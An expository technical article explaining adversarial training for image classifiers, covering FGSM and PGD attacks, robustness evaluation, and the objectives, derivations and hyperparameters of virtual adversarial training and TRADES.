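# TRADES and virtual adversarial training: objectives, hyperparameters and robustness trade-offs

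## Adversarial examples, perturbation budgets and adversarial training

TRADES and virtual adversarial training (VAT) train a neural network classifier so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change its prediction. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) presented VAT as a regulariser, an addition to training that helps a network do well on data outside its training set, and one that works even when many training examples have no labels. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) presented TRADES as a defence against an attacker who tampers with inputs. Both methods build on adversarial training, in which the network trains on inputs altered to mislead it.

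### Predictions, cross-entropy and KL divergence

An image classifier takes in a list of pixel values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and computes one score for each class. These scores are the logits, z₁, z₂ and so on. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The prediction is the class with the highest probability.

Training adjusts the network's weights θ to lower a loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives the true class y. It is zero when p_y is 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. More generally, the cross-entropy between two distributions p and q is −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ. A true label is the special case in which p puts all its weight on class y, leaving only the term −log q_y, where q is the network's output.

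Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the cross-entropy of p and q minus the entropy of p, which makes it zero when the two distributions are equal:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose a three-class network outputs p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for an image and q = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) for a slightly altered copy, so the predicted class changes from the first to the second. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 0.7 log(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.1), or 0.39 − 0.18 + 0 ≈ 0.21. Swapping p and q gives about 0.23, so the order matters. VAT depends on the fact that this calculation doesn't use the true label.

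### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which showed that a change too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify an image. Random noise was far less effective. In experiments on handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data.

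*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that even a linear model can have adversarial examples. A linear unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds the results. If an attacker changes every input by a tiny amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output increases by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. With hundreds or thousands of inputs, these imperceptible changes add up to a large one, whereas random changes mostly cancel out.

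Researchers use a norm to measure the size of a perturbation δ, the vector of changes to the input's coordinates. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of Σ δᵢ². The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the attacker may use, so its value means little unless the norm is specified. In a digit image of 784 pixels, changing one pixel by 0.3 gives a perturbation of size 0.3 under both norms. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 leaves the L∞ norm at 0.3 but raises the L2 norm to 0.3 × √784 = 8.4.

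For small colour photographs, the common L∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker can change every value by up to eight levels. Budgets above 0.5 are not sensible, because the attacker could then turn any image into a uniform grey and no classifier could recover the label.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack within a stated budget. Ideally, robust accuracy would count an input only if no change within the budget could make the network misclassify it. A real attack may miss some changes that would cause an error, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the ideal figure, and a weak attack overstates robustness.

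### FGSM and PGD

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes how the loss responds to each weight, can equally well compute how it responds to each pixel. The result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Goodfellow and colleagues used it for a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

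The sign of the gradient appears because the L∞ norm lets each coordinate change by up to ε, regardless of the others. If the loss were linear, the attacker would increase it most by changing every coordinate by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. An L2 budget instead limits the length of the whole perturbation to ε, so the best step for a linear loss is along the gradient, rescaled to that length.

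FGSM is a crude attack, but it can sharply reduce accuracy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a digit classifier whose accuracy fell from 99.2% on clean images to 6.4% under FGSM with ε = 0.3.

The loss is not linear, though, and a gradient taken at the original image may be a poor guide at the far edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Under an L∞ budget it runs as follows:

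1. Start from the clean input, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Take its sign, and move every coordinate by the step size η in that direction.
4. Project the result back into the allowed region: clip each coordinate of the total change to the range from −ε to ε, and each pixel to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat from the second step until K iterations are complete.

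In one line, with Π for the projection:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + η · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)))

Many papers write α for the step size, and "PGD-20" means PGD with 20 iterations. For colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. If the attack starts at the clean image and the gradient for some pixel keeps its sign, the change to that pixel reaches the limit after four steps. A fifth step would increase the change to 10, but the projection reduces it to 8.

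Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD searches for adversarial examples by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone would not do much better. The conjecture has held up reasonably well for networks trained with their method, but much less well for some other defences.

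### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

PGD adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, puts the attack inside the training loop. Its objective is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack: find the allowed change that most raises the loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on what the attack produced. In practice the program runs K steps of PGD on each batch and then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their true labels. A result in optimisation, Danskin's theorem, justifies using the gradient at the worst-case point to update the weights. Its assumptions do not strictly hold for these networks, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, but in the experiments the adversarial loss fell consistently all the same.

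On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the resulting network had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8% under PGD-20 at a budget of 8/255. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, trained a similar network without adversarial training and measured 95.01% clean and 0.00% robust accuracy. Adversarial training thus raised robust accuracy considerably but lowered clean accuracy by nearly eight points. TRADES was an attempt to let the designer control this trade-off.

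Adversarial training also takes more computation. Every inner step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary weight update, so training with K steps takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. Shafahi and colleagues reported 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 minutes for seven-step adversarial training.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made adversarial training faster by using a single FGSM step from a random starting point, and reached about 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in six minutes. When they raised the step size to twice the budget, robust accuracy under PGD fell to zero, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting. The gap between fast and multi-step training has since narrowed. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes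 a fast method with a safeguard against this failure. In its CIFAR-10 comparison, only a multi-step method that required several times as much computation performed better.

### Attack settings, gradient masking and AutoAttack

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker lacks this access and must either query the network and observe its outputs or build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope that they transfer. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 50.0% accuracy under white-box PGD with seven steps, 64.2% when the same attack computed its examples on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when it computed them on a copy trained only on clean images.

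An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen published defences they examined, although the defences' developers had already tested nearly all of them with some kind of adaptive attack.

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients do not lead an attack to nearby adversarial examples, so the network looks more robust than it is. One sign is a black-box attack that succeeds more often than a white-box one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of those completely and one partially.

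AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and a black-box attack that uses random search. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. AutoAttack is still the usual standard for measuring robustness. For example, *VanillaBench* (2026) takes its robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores them with AutoAttack.

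The choice of attack can substantially change the measured robustness of a TRADES network. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a clean accuracy of 84.02% for a mid-sized network trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10. The network's robust accuracy was 57.83% under FGSM, 51.59% under PGD-20, 50.48% under PGD-100 and 46.98% under AutoAttack. Even the AutoAttack figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, recommended it as a minimal test, and Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automatic procedure can replace an attack fitted to the defence.

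### The datasets

Most of the experiments on VAT and TRADES use a handful of image collections:

- **MNIST:** handwritten digits in greyscale, 784 pixels each, with 60,000 training images.
- **SVHN (Street View House Numbers):** colour photographs of digits on buildings.
- **CIFAR-10:** colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, ships and lorries.
- **CIFAR-100:** photographs of the same size in a hundred classes, which makes it considerably harder.
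- **Tiny ImageNet:** a reduced version of the large ImageNet photograph collection, with 200 classes.

MNIST is now too easy a benchmark to distinguish good defences from average ones. As of 2026, researchers still regularly use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

### What VAT and TRADES have in common

PGD adversarial training asks for the right label on the perturbed input. VAT and TRADES split that demand in two. They keep the ordinary loss, which rewards the correct label on the clean input, and add a penalty on the largest change in the network's own predicted probabilities that a perturbation within the budget can cause:

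total loss = ordinary loss + weight × largest change in prediction

The penalty compares the network's output on an image with its output on nearby versions of that image. If the network is confidently wrong about an image and gives the same output everywhere nearby, the penalty is zero, and only the ordinary loss pushes it towards the right answer. A larger weight on the penalty favours stability around clean inputs at the risk of lower accuracy on them. Because the penalty doesn't use true labels, it can also be computed on unlabelled images.

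## How virtual adversarial training works

VAT began as a way to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples closely but does worse on new ones. A common remedy is to favour networks whose output changes smoothly with the input. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) proposed local distributional smoothness (LDS), a measure of smoothness that depends only on the network's predicted probabilities.

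Local distributional smoothness (LDS) at an input x is the negative of the largest KL divergence between the model's predicted distributions at x and x + r, over all perturbations r with L2 length at most ε. It is zero if the prediction stays the same for all these perturbations, and negative otherwise. Training maximises the average log-probability of the correct labels plus a weight times the average LDS.

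### The objective

In their 2017 restatement, Miyato and colleagues reversed the sign, so that LDS became the divergence itself and a larger value now meant a less smooth network. They also renamed the weight α. The objective became

minimise over θ: ℓ(θ) + α · R(θ)

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss on the labelled examples and R is the average, over all labelled and unlabelled inputs x, of

KL( p(y|x, θ̂) ‖ p(y|x + r, θ) )

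Here p(y|x, θ) is the network's output distribution, θ stands for the weights that training adjusts, and θ̂ for their current values, which count as constants. The perturbation r is different for each input:

r = the vector with ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε that maximises KL( p(y|x, θ̂) ‖ p(y|x + r, θ̂) )

The two main settings to choose are ε and α. Miyato and colleagues kept α at 1 in all their benchmark comparisons and tuned only ε.

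Weight decay, the most common smoothness penalty, is instead proportional to the sum of the squared weights. For linear regression with noise variance σ², the 2015 version of LDS is −ε²‖θ‖²/(2σ²), which is weight decay with a particular coefficient. But if we write each weight as the cube of another parameter and apply weight decay to those parameters, it favours a different solution, while the VAT penalty for any given function stays the same. This difference matters more in a deep network, where the effect of a weight in one layer depends on the weights in all the later ones.

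### The virtual label and the fixed clean prediction

The adversarial training of Goodfellow and colleagues searches for the small change to an image that most increases the loss on the true label, so it needs labelled images. VAT instead uses the network's current prediction, p(y|x, θ̂), as the label for both labelled and unlabelled images. This "virtual" label, which gives the method its name, is a full distribution over the classes, such as 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% fox. Miyato and colleagues argued that using the prediction as a label is reasonable because it should be close to the truth when there are many labelled examples, but this argument is weaker when there are few.

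During the weight update, VAT holds the clean prediction fixed and uses it as the target, called the virtual label, for the perturbed image. Because the target's entropy is constant, minimising the KL divergence is equivalent to training with cross-entropy on the perturbed image. If the clean prediction could change, the network could also reduce the penalty by moving that prediction towards the one on the perturbed image.

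The main argument for holding the clean prediction fixed is empirical. In the 2015 experiments, Miyato and colleagues got better results on new data when they did so. Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, also found it important when he repeated one of the VAT experiments on CIFAR-10. But when he applied a related penalty to a generative adversarial network, a system that learns to produce images by competing against a second network, letting both outputs move worked best. An implementation from Idiap, a Swiss research institute, holds the clean prediction fixed with a single instruction that blocks the gradient from flowing through the clean output.

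VAT also treats r as a constant when computing the gradient for the weight update, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. When Miyato and colleagues included that dependence in 2015, the extra term fluctuated so much that the penalty stopped working as a regulariser. PGD adversarial training also treats its perturbation as a constant.

### Finding the worst perturbation

VAT can't find its perturbation with one gradient at the clean input, as FGSM does. Let D(r) be the KL divergence between the clean prediction and the prediction at x + r. D is never negative, and it is zero at r = 0, where the two predictions are identical. So r = 0 is a minimum, and the gradient of D there is zero and provides no direction for the perturbation.

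The zero gradient can cause trouble in practice. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) traced a bug in software for robust reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. The software penalises the same kind of KL divergence, here between the agent's choices in a state and in a perturbed copy of that state. The search for the perturbation starts at the unperturbed state, where the gradient is zero, and relies on added noise to move away from it. A coding error made the noise negligible early in training, and most later codebases inherited the error.

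VAT uses the curvature of D instead. Since D and its gradient are both zero at r = 0, the first term that remains in the Taylor expansion is the quadratic one:

D(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of D at r = 0. The problem is now to maximise rᵀHr over vectors r of length at most ε.

The solution uses the eigenvectors of H, the directions u in which multiplying by H only changes a vector's length: Hu = λu. The factor λ is the eigenvalue. Because H is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors u₁, u₂ and so on, and because D has a minimum at r = 0, no eigenvalue is negative. If cᵢ is the component of r along uᵢ, then

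rᵀHr = λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …

while the squares of the components add up to at most ε². The best choice is to spend the whole budget on the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. So the worst perturbation is approximately r = εu₁, where u₁ is the dominant eigenvector.

#### The structure of H

Abbas, Kivinen and Raiko (2016), in *Understanding Regularization by Virtual Adversarial Training, Ladder Networks and Others*, identified this matrix as a Fisher information matrix, a standard measure in statistics of how strongly a distribution depends on its parameters. Here the input x plays the part of the parameters:

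H = Σᵢ pᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ, with gᵢ = ∇ₓ log pᵢ

The sum runs over the classes, so H depends only on how sensitive each class's log-probability is to the input. The vectors pᵢgᵢ add up to zero because the probabilities always add up to one, so the number of non-zero eigenvalues of H is at most the number of classes minus one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, but with ten classes, at most nine independent directions affect the prediction to second order.

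The full matrix for such an image has over nine million entries, and the time needed to find its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of inputs. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, based an attack on the same eigenvector and timed several ways of finding it. On CIFAR-10, a full decomposition took 1.49 seconds and power iteration, the method VAT uses, took 0.28 seconds. On ImageNet's much larger images, the full decomposition was intractable.

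#### Power iteration

Power iteration starts from a random unit vector d and repeatedly multiplies it by H, rescaling it to length one each time:

d ← Hd / ‖Hd‖

Each multiplication scales the component of d along uᵢ by λᵢ, so the component along u₁ gradually becomes the largest. After K iterations, the ratio of the u₂ component to the u₁ component has been multiplied by (λ₂/λ₁)ᴷ. If λ₁ is ten times λ₂, two iterations shrink this ratio a hundredfold. The method fails if the starting vector is exactly perpendicular to u₁, but a random vector almost never is.

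This still seems to need H. But power iteration only uses the product Hd, and a finite difference can approximate that. The Hessian describes how the gradient changes as r moves away from zero, so for a small number ξ,

Hd ≈ (∇D(ξd) − ∇D(0)) / ξ = ∇D(ξd) / ξ

The gradient at zero drops out, so the property that ruled out FGSM now saves a calculation. Rescaling to length one removes the division by ξ as well. What remains is

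d ← ∇D(ξd) / ‖∇D(ξd)‖

The method moves the input a tiny distance ξ in a random direction, computes the gradient of the KL divergence there by backpropagation, and keeps the gradient's direction. Miyato and colleagues set ξ to 10⁻⁶ throughout. The exact value may not matter much, since Terjék used ξ = 10 in his generative networks and saw no significant effect from changing it. Hd can also be calculated exactly, but in 2015 this was awkward to program in some of the standard deep learning software.

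One iteration is usually enough. Miyato and colleagues saw no notable improvement from more iterations in their experiments and inferred that λ₁ was much larger than λ₂, but they warned that other datasets and networks might need more. Andam and colleagues also found one iteration sufficient in their setting. Their variant for L∞ budgets keeps only the sign of the gradient, and one iteration of it estimated the worst KL divergence better than ten steps of the noisy gradient search it replaced.

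Solving the quadratic problem exactly is also feasible when there are few classes. In *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recover u₁ from a matrix with one row and one column per class, ten by ten for CIFAR-10. Building this matrix requires a separate input gradient for each class, whereas an iteration of VAT requires one gradient regardless of the number of classes. Unlike VAT, they train on the perturbed images with their true labels.

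### One training step

With K iterations, a VAT update runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of inputs, with or without labels. Compute the clean predictions and store them as constants.
2. For each input, draw a random vector from a Gaussian distribution and rescale it to length one. This is d.
3. Compute the prediction at x + ξd and backpropagate the KL divergence to the input. Rescale the resulting gradient to length one and make it the new d. Do this K times.
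4. Set r = εd.
5. Compute the prediction at x + r, and backpropagate the average KL divergence to the weights, with r and the clean predictions held constant.
6. Multiply this gradient by α, add the gradient of the loss on labelled examples, and update the weights.

Each training step takes K + 2 backpropagations, with K for the adversarial perturbation search, one for the penalty and one for the labelled loss. With K = 1, this is about three times the work of ordinary training, compared with about eight times for seven-step PGD adversarial training.

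The algorithm printed in the 2017 VAT paper omits the fourth step, multiplication by ε, so r has length one whatever the value of ε. This is clearly a mistake, since the factor appears in the paper's equations and in the 2015 algorithm. The version in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a library of attacks and defences, also includes it, adding ε·d to the input in its last line. That version is much slower than the original because it estimates the gradient one input coordinate at a time, which takes more than 3,000 network evaluations per iteration for a CIFAR-10 image.

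The example commands in *vat tf*, the code that Miyato and colleagues released, set ε to 10.0 for CIFAR-10 and 2.5 for SVHN. Because of the missing factor, a program that followed the printed algorithm would use perturbations a tenth of the intended length on CIFAR-10. An ε of 10 is not comparable with a budget in pixel values, because the CIFAR-10 images first go through whitening, a transformation that removes the correlations between pixels and puts them on a common scale.

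Researchers still use VAT with little change. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) repeats the derivation, from the zero gradient to power iteration, for a radio signal classifier. *CPDA* (2026) adds the VAT penalty to a method for adapting a time-series classifier from one data source to another.

### The strength of the penalty

Substituting r = εu₁ into the quadratic approximation gives the size of the penalty at one input:

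D(εu₁) ≈ ½ε² · u₁ᵀHu₁ = ½ε²λ₁

When ε is small, the penalty with weight α adds about ½αε²λ₁ to the loss, averaged over the inputs. Doubling ε therefore has about the same effect as quadrupling α. For larger ε, the approximation fails and the two settings are no longer interchangeable. Miyato and colleagues recommend tuning ε first, because tuning it alone gave satisfactory results in their MNIST experiments.

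A small classifier shows how this works. Take a logistic classifier with two inputs and two classes, which gives the first class the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θᵀx)). Let its weights be θ = (3, 4), so that ‖θ‖² = 25. For this model H = p(1 − p)θθᵀ, and its only non-zero eigenvalue is

λ₁ = p(1 − p)‖θ‖²

At an input where p = 0.5, the matrix H has rows (2.25, 3) and (3, 4). Its largest eigenvalue is 0.25 × 25 = 6.25, and the corresponding eigenvector is (0.6, 0.8), the direction of the weights.

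Suppose power iteration starts from d = (1, 0). Multiplying by H gives (2.25, 3), which has length 3.75, and rescaling gives (0.6, 0.8). One iteration finds the exact answer because H has only one non-zero eigenvalue. The method fails only if d starts perpendicular to the weights, at (0.8, −0.6) or its opposite, because the product is then zero.

With ε = 0.1 the perturbation is r = (0.06, 0.08). It raises θᵀx by 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5, and p rises from 0.5 to about 0.622. The exact KL divergence is

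0.5 log(0.5/0.622) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.378) ≈ 0.0309

and the approximation gives ½ × 0.01 × 6.25 = 0.03125, an error of about 1%. With ε = 1 the approximation gives 3.13 but the exact value is only 1.81.

The factor p(1 − p) also makes the penalty greatest at inputs near the decision boundary, where the classifier is undecided. At p = 0.99, λ₁ falls from 6.25 to about 0.25, so the same budget produces a penalty one twenty-fifth as large. Training can reduce the penalty by moving the boundary away from the data. Unlabelled inputs contribute to the penalty as much as labelled ones do.

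#### The sign of the perturbation

Zhao and colleagues point out that an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary. The quadratic approximation gives r and −r the same value, but the true KL divergence usually differs between them. Suppose the logistic classifier gives p = 0.9. With ε = 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.0129 for a perturbation that makes the classifier less confident and 0.0099 for the opposite perturbation. With ε = 1, the values are 2.26 and 0.40, so a search that picks the wrong sign misses most of the possible change.

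Power iteration does not prevent this. H has no negative eigenvalues, so multiplying by it never reverses a component of d, and the random starting vector determines the sign. The attack of Zhao and colleagues checks whether the perturbation increases the loss and reverses it if not. Shadow, a software library for semi-supervised learning, offers a similar optional correction that requires slightly more computation. The original VAT code has no such correction, according to Shadow.

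### Comparison with random perturbations

Random perturbation training is a simpler way to make a network smooth. It uses the VAT objective with K = 0, which skips the search and makes r a random vector of length ε. Training networks on noisy inputs is much older than VAT, so comparing random perturbation training with VAT tests whether the search justifies its extra computation.

The quadratic approximation shows how the two penalties differ. For a random direction in n dimensions, the average of rᵀHr is ε² times the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by n. The average penalty is therefore

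½ε² · (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ) / n

VAT penalises the largest eigenvalue, while random perturbation training penalises the average of all the eigenvalues. In the logistic example, with n = 2, the random penalty is half the VAT penalty. The gap is far wider for images. A digit classifier with 784 inputs has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, so for the same small ε the random penalty is at most 9/784 of the VAT penalty, or about 1%.

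A fair comparison must therefore allow longer random perturbations. In their supervised MNIST experiments, Miyato and colleagues searched ε up to 50 for random perturbation training and up to 5 for VAT. They used a fully connected network with four hidden layers and chose the settings on 10,000 images held back from training. They ran each method ten times on MNIST and three times on CIFAR-10. The table gives the average error rate on unmodified test images, so it measures clean accuracy and not robustness to attack.

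| Training method | MNIST test error | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.11% | 6.67% |
| Random perturbation training | 0.84% | 6.30% |
| Adversarial training, L∞ | 0.79% | not reported |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 0.71% | not reported |
| VAT | 0.64% | 5.81% |

VAT had the lowest error on both datasets. It even did better than adversarial training with an L2 budget, which uses the true label to choose its perturbation, but the difference was small. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, VAT made 64 errors and adversarial training made 71, with standard deviations between runs of five and three errors respectively. VAT's advantage over random perturbations, about 20 errors, was much clearer.

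These results are from 2017, when VAT did not hold the record on either dataset. Ladder networks, which use a more elaborate architecture, had reached 0.57% error on MNIST, and a 190-layer network called DenseNet had reached 3.46% on CIFAR-10. Miyato and colleagues used an ordinary network for CIFAR-10 so that any improvement over the baseline would come from the penalty, not the architecture.

An earlier experiment shows the effect of the search when data are very scarce. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues trained a small network to separate two classes in each of two synthetic datasets, using only 16 training points per dataset. One dataset was a pair of crescents and the other a pair of circles, both drawn in the plane and embedded in 100 dimensions. Only adversarial training and VAT consistently found the intended boundary on both. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during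 training, failed on the crescents, and random perturbation training failed on the circles. Smoothness alone was not enough, because weight decay, dropout and random perturbations could all smooth the network by flattening its output everywhere, which reduced accuracy.

### Why the search helps

VAT's advantage over random perturbations might come from steadier training. A random perturbation points in a different direction at every update, which makes the gradient of the penalty noisy, whereas power iteration finds roughly the same direction each time. Miyato and colleagues measured this noise as the standard deviation of the gradient relative to its average size. On MNIST, the noise was up to three times as large for random perturbations as for VAT.

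To test whether the noise explained the difference, they averaged the gradients from nine independent random perturbations at every update. This divided the standard deviation due to the perturbations by three, which brought the noise at the start of training down to VAT's level or below. They also gave random perturbation training its best value of α, which was 7. VAT, with α = 1 and a single perturbation, still had the lower error.

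Noise therefore explains only part of VAT's advantage, and the rest probably comes from taking the maximum instead of the average. If a network is sensitive in one direction and stable in the others, a random perturbation mostly tests directions that need no correction. The experiment may have favored VAT, because both methods used ε = 2.0, which suited VAT, and a larger α may not fully make up for a short random perturbation. But random perturbation training also did worse than VAT in the main MNIST comparison, where its ε was chosen separately.

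## How TRADES works

TRADES (TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization) uses nearly the same penalty as VAT, but Zhang and colleagues came to it by looking for a training loss that bounds a network's error under attack. They proved their bound for two classes, then used what they called heuristics to turn it into an algorithm for any number of classes.

### Natural error and boundary error

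With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1 and the network outputs a single score f(x). The sign of the score is the prediction, so the network is right when f(x)y is positive. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the score is zero.

Robust error, R_rob, is one minus robust accuracy, here under an ideal attack that never misses a possible misclassification. It has two parts. Natural error, R_nat, is one minus clean accuracy. Boundary error, R_bdy, is the share that the network gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where an attacker can push them across. Every successful attack falls into exactly one of these groups, so

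R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020), a study of how robustness differs between classes, measured natural and boundary error for networks trained with TRADES. With β = 1, natural error was 8.0% and boundary error was 40.1%, for a robust error of 48.1%. With the heavier penalty of β = 6, natural error rose 2.6 points to 10.6% and boundary error fell 8 points to 32.1%, for a robust error of 42.7%.

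### Classification-calibrated losses

Gradient descent can't minimise these errors directly. Each input counts as either 0 or 1, so a tiny change to the weights usually leaves the count unchanged and the gradient is zero. Even without an attacker, finding the classifier with the fewest errors is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

The usual remedy is a surrogate loss φ(f(x)y), which is large when the score has the wrong sign and small when it is well on the right side. A surrogate is only useful if lowering it also leads to the right predictions. Suppose that inputs of a certain kind have the label +1 with probability 0.7. The best possible prediction for them is +1. If the network gives them all the score s, their average loss is

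0.7 φ(s) + 0.3 φ(−s)

A loss is classification-calibrated if, for every class probability except 0.5, the lowest average loss over scores with the wrong sign (or zero) is higher than the lowest over all scores. This means the network can't reach the minimum loss while predicting the less likely class. The definition excludes 0.5 because neither class is the better guess there.

For the logistic loss with base-2 logarithms, φ(a) = log₂(1 + exp(−a)), the best score in this example is about 0.85, with an average loss of 0.881. The best score that is not positive is 0, with an average loss of 1. Choosing the wrong side therefore raises the average surrogate loss by at least 0.119 and raises the network's error rate by 0.4, from 30% to 70%.

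The function ψ(t) gives the smallest excess surrogate loss that a classifier with excess error t can have. The table gives ψ for four calibrated losses.

| Loss | φ(a) | ψ(t) | ψ(0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(1 − a, 0) | t | 0.4 |
| Sigmoid | 1 − tanh(a) | t | 0.4 |
| Exponential | exp(−a) | 1 − √(1 − t²) | 0.083 |
| Logistic | log₂(1 + exp(−a)) | ½(1 − t) log₂(1 − t) + ½(1 + t) log₂(1 + t) | 0.119 |

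Write R_φ for the average surrogate loss, and an asterisk for the lowest value that any classifier can reach. In 2006 Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved that

R_nat(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R*_φ )

where ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of ψ. So if the logistic loss is within 0.119 of its minimum, natural error is within 0.4 of its own minimum. As the surrogate loss approaches its minimum, so does natural error.

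### The upper bound

Theorem 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues extends this result to robust error. For any classifier f, any data distribution and any λ > 0,

R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R*_φ ) + E[ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of φ( f(x′)f(x)/λ ) ]

The loss φ must be calibrated, never negative, and at least 1 at zero. The proof is short:

1. Split robust error into natural error and boundary error. The 2006 result bounds the natural part and gives the first term on the right.
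2. Boundary error counts inputs that are near the boundary and correctly classified. Dropping the second condition can only increase the count.
3. An input is near the boundary if some x′ within the budget has a score of the opposite sign, or zero, so that f(x′)f(x) ≤ 0. Dividing by λ does not change the sign.
4. The four losses in the table all decrease and equal 1 at zero, so φ is at least 1 for every such input. Its average is therefore at least as large as the count.

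Only the first term uses the label. The second term compares the network's score at x with its score at x′, so the TRADES penalty, like VAT's, needs no labels.

The bound is loose for two reasons. An input that is both misclassified and near the boundary contributes to both terms, although it is counted only once in the robust error. φ also overestimates the count, since it can be well above 1 for an input near the boundary and above 0 for an input far from it. When λ is very large, the argument of φ is close to zero everywhere, so the penalty is about 1 for every input. The bound is then useless, because no error can exceed 1. In training, the penalty is nearly constant, so only the clean loss still affects the network. When λ is very small, the penalty dominates, and the network can keep it small by giving every input the same class.

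The left-hand side also measures the difference between robust error and the best possible natural error. For some data distributions, no classifier can bring that difference close to zero, because accuracy and robustness conflict.

### What the lower bound proves

Theorem 3.2 gives a matching lower bound. For any t between 0 and 1, there are a distribution, a classifier and a λ for which the left-hand side equals t and the right-hand side is larger by an arbitrarily small amount. The theorem requires one extra condition, that φ(a) approaches zero as a grows, which all four losses in the table meet. Therefore, no smaller upper bound of the same form holds for every distribution and classifier.

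This result covers the worst case and does not imply that the bound is tight for a particular dataset, network or λ. The proof uses an unusual example with only two possible inputs, both more likely to be positive than negative, and a classifier that gives both a negative score.

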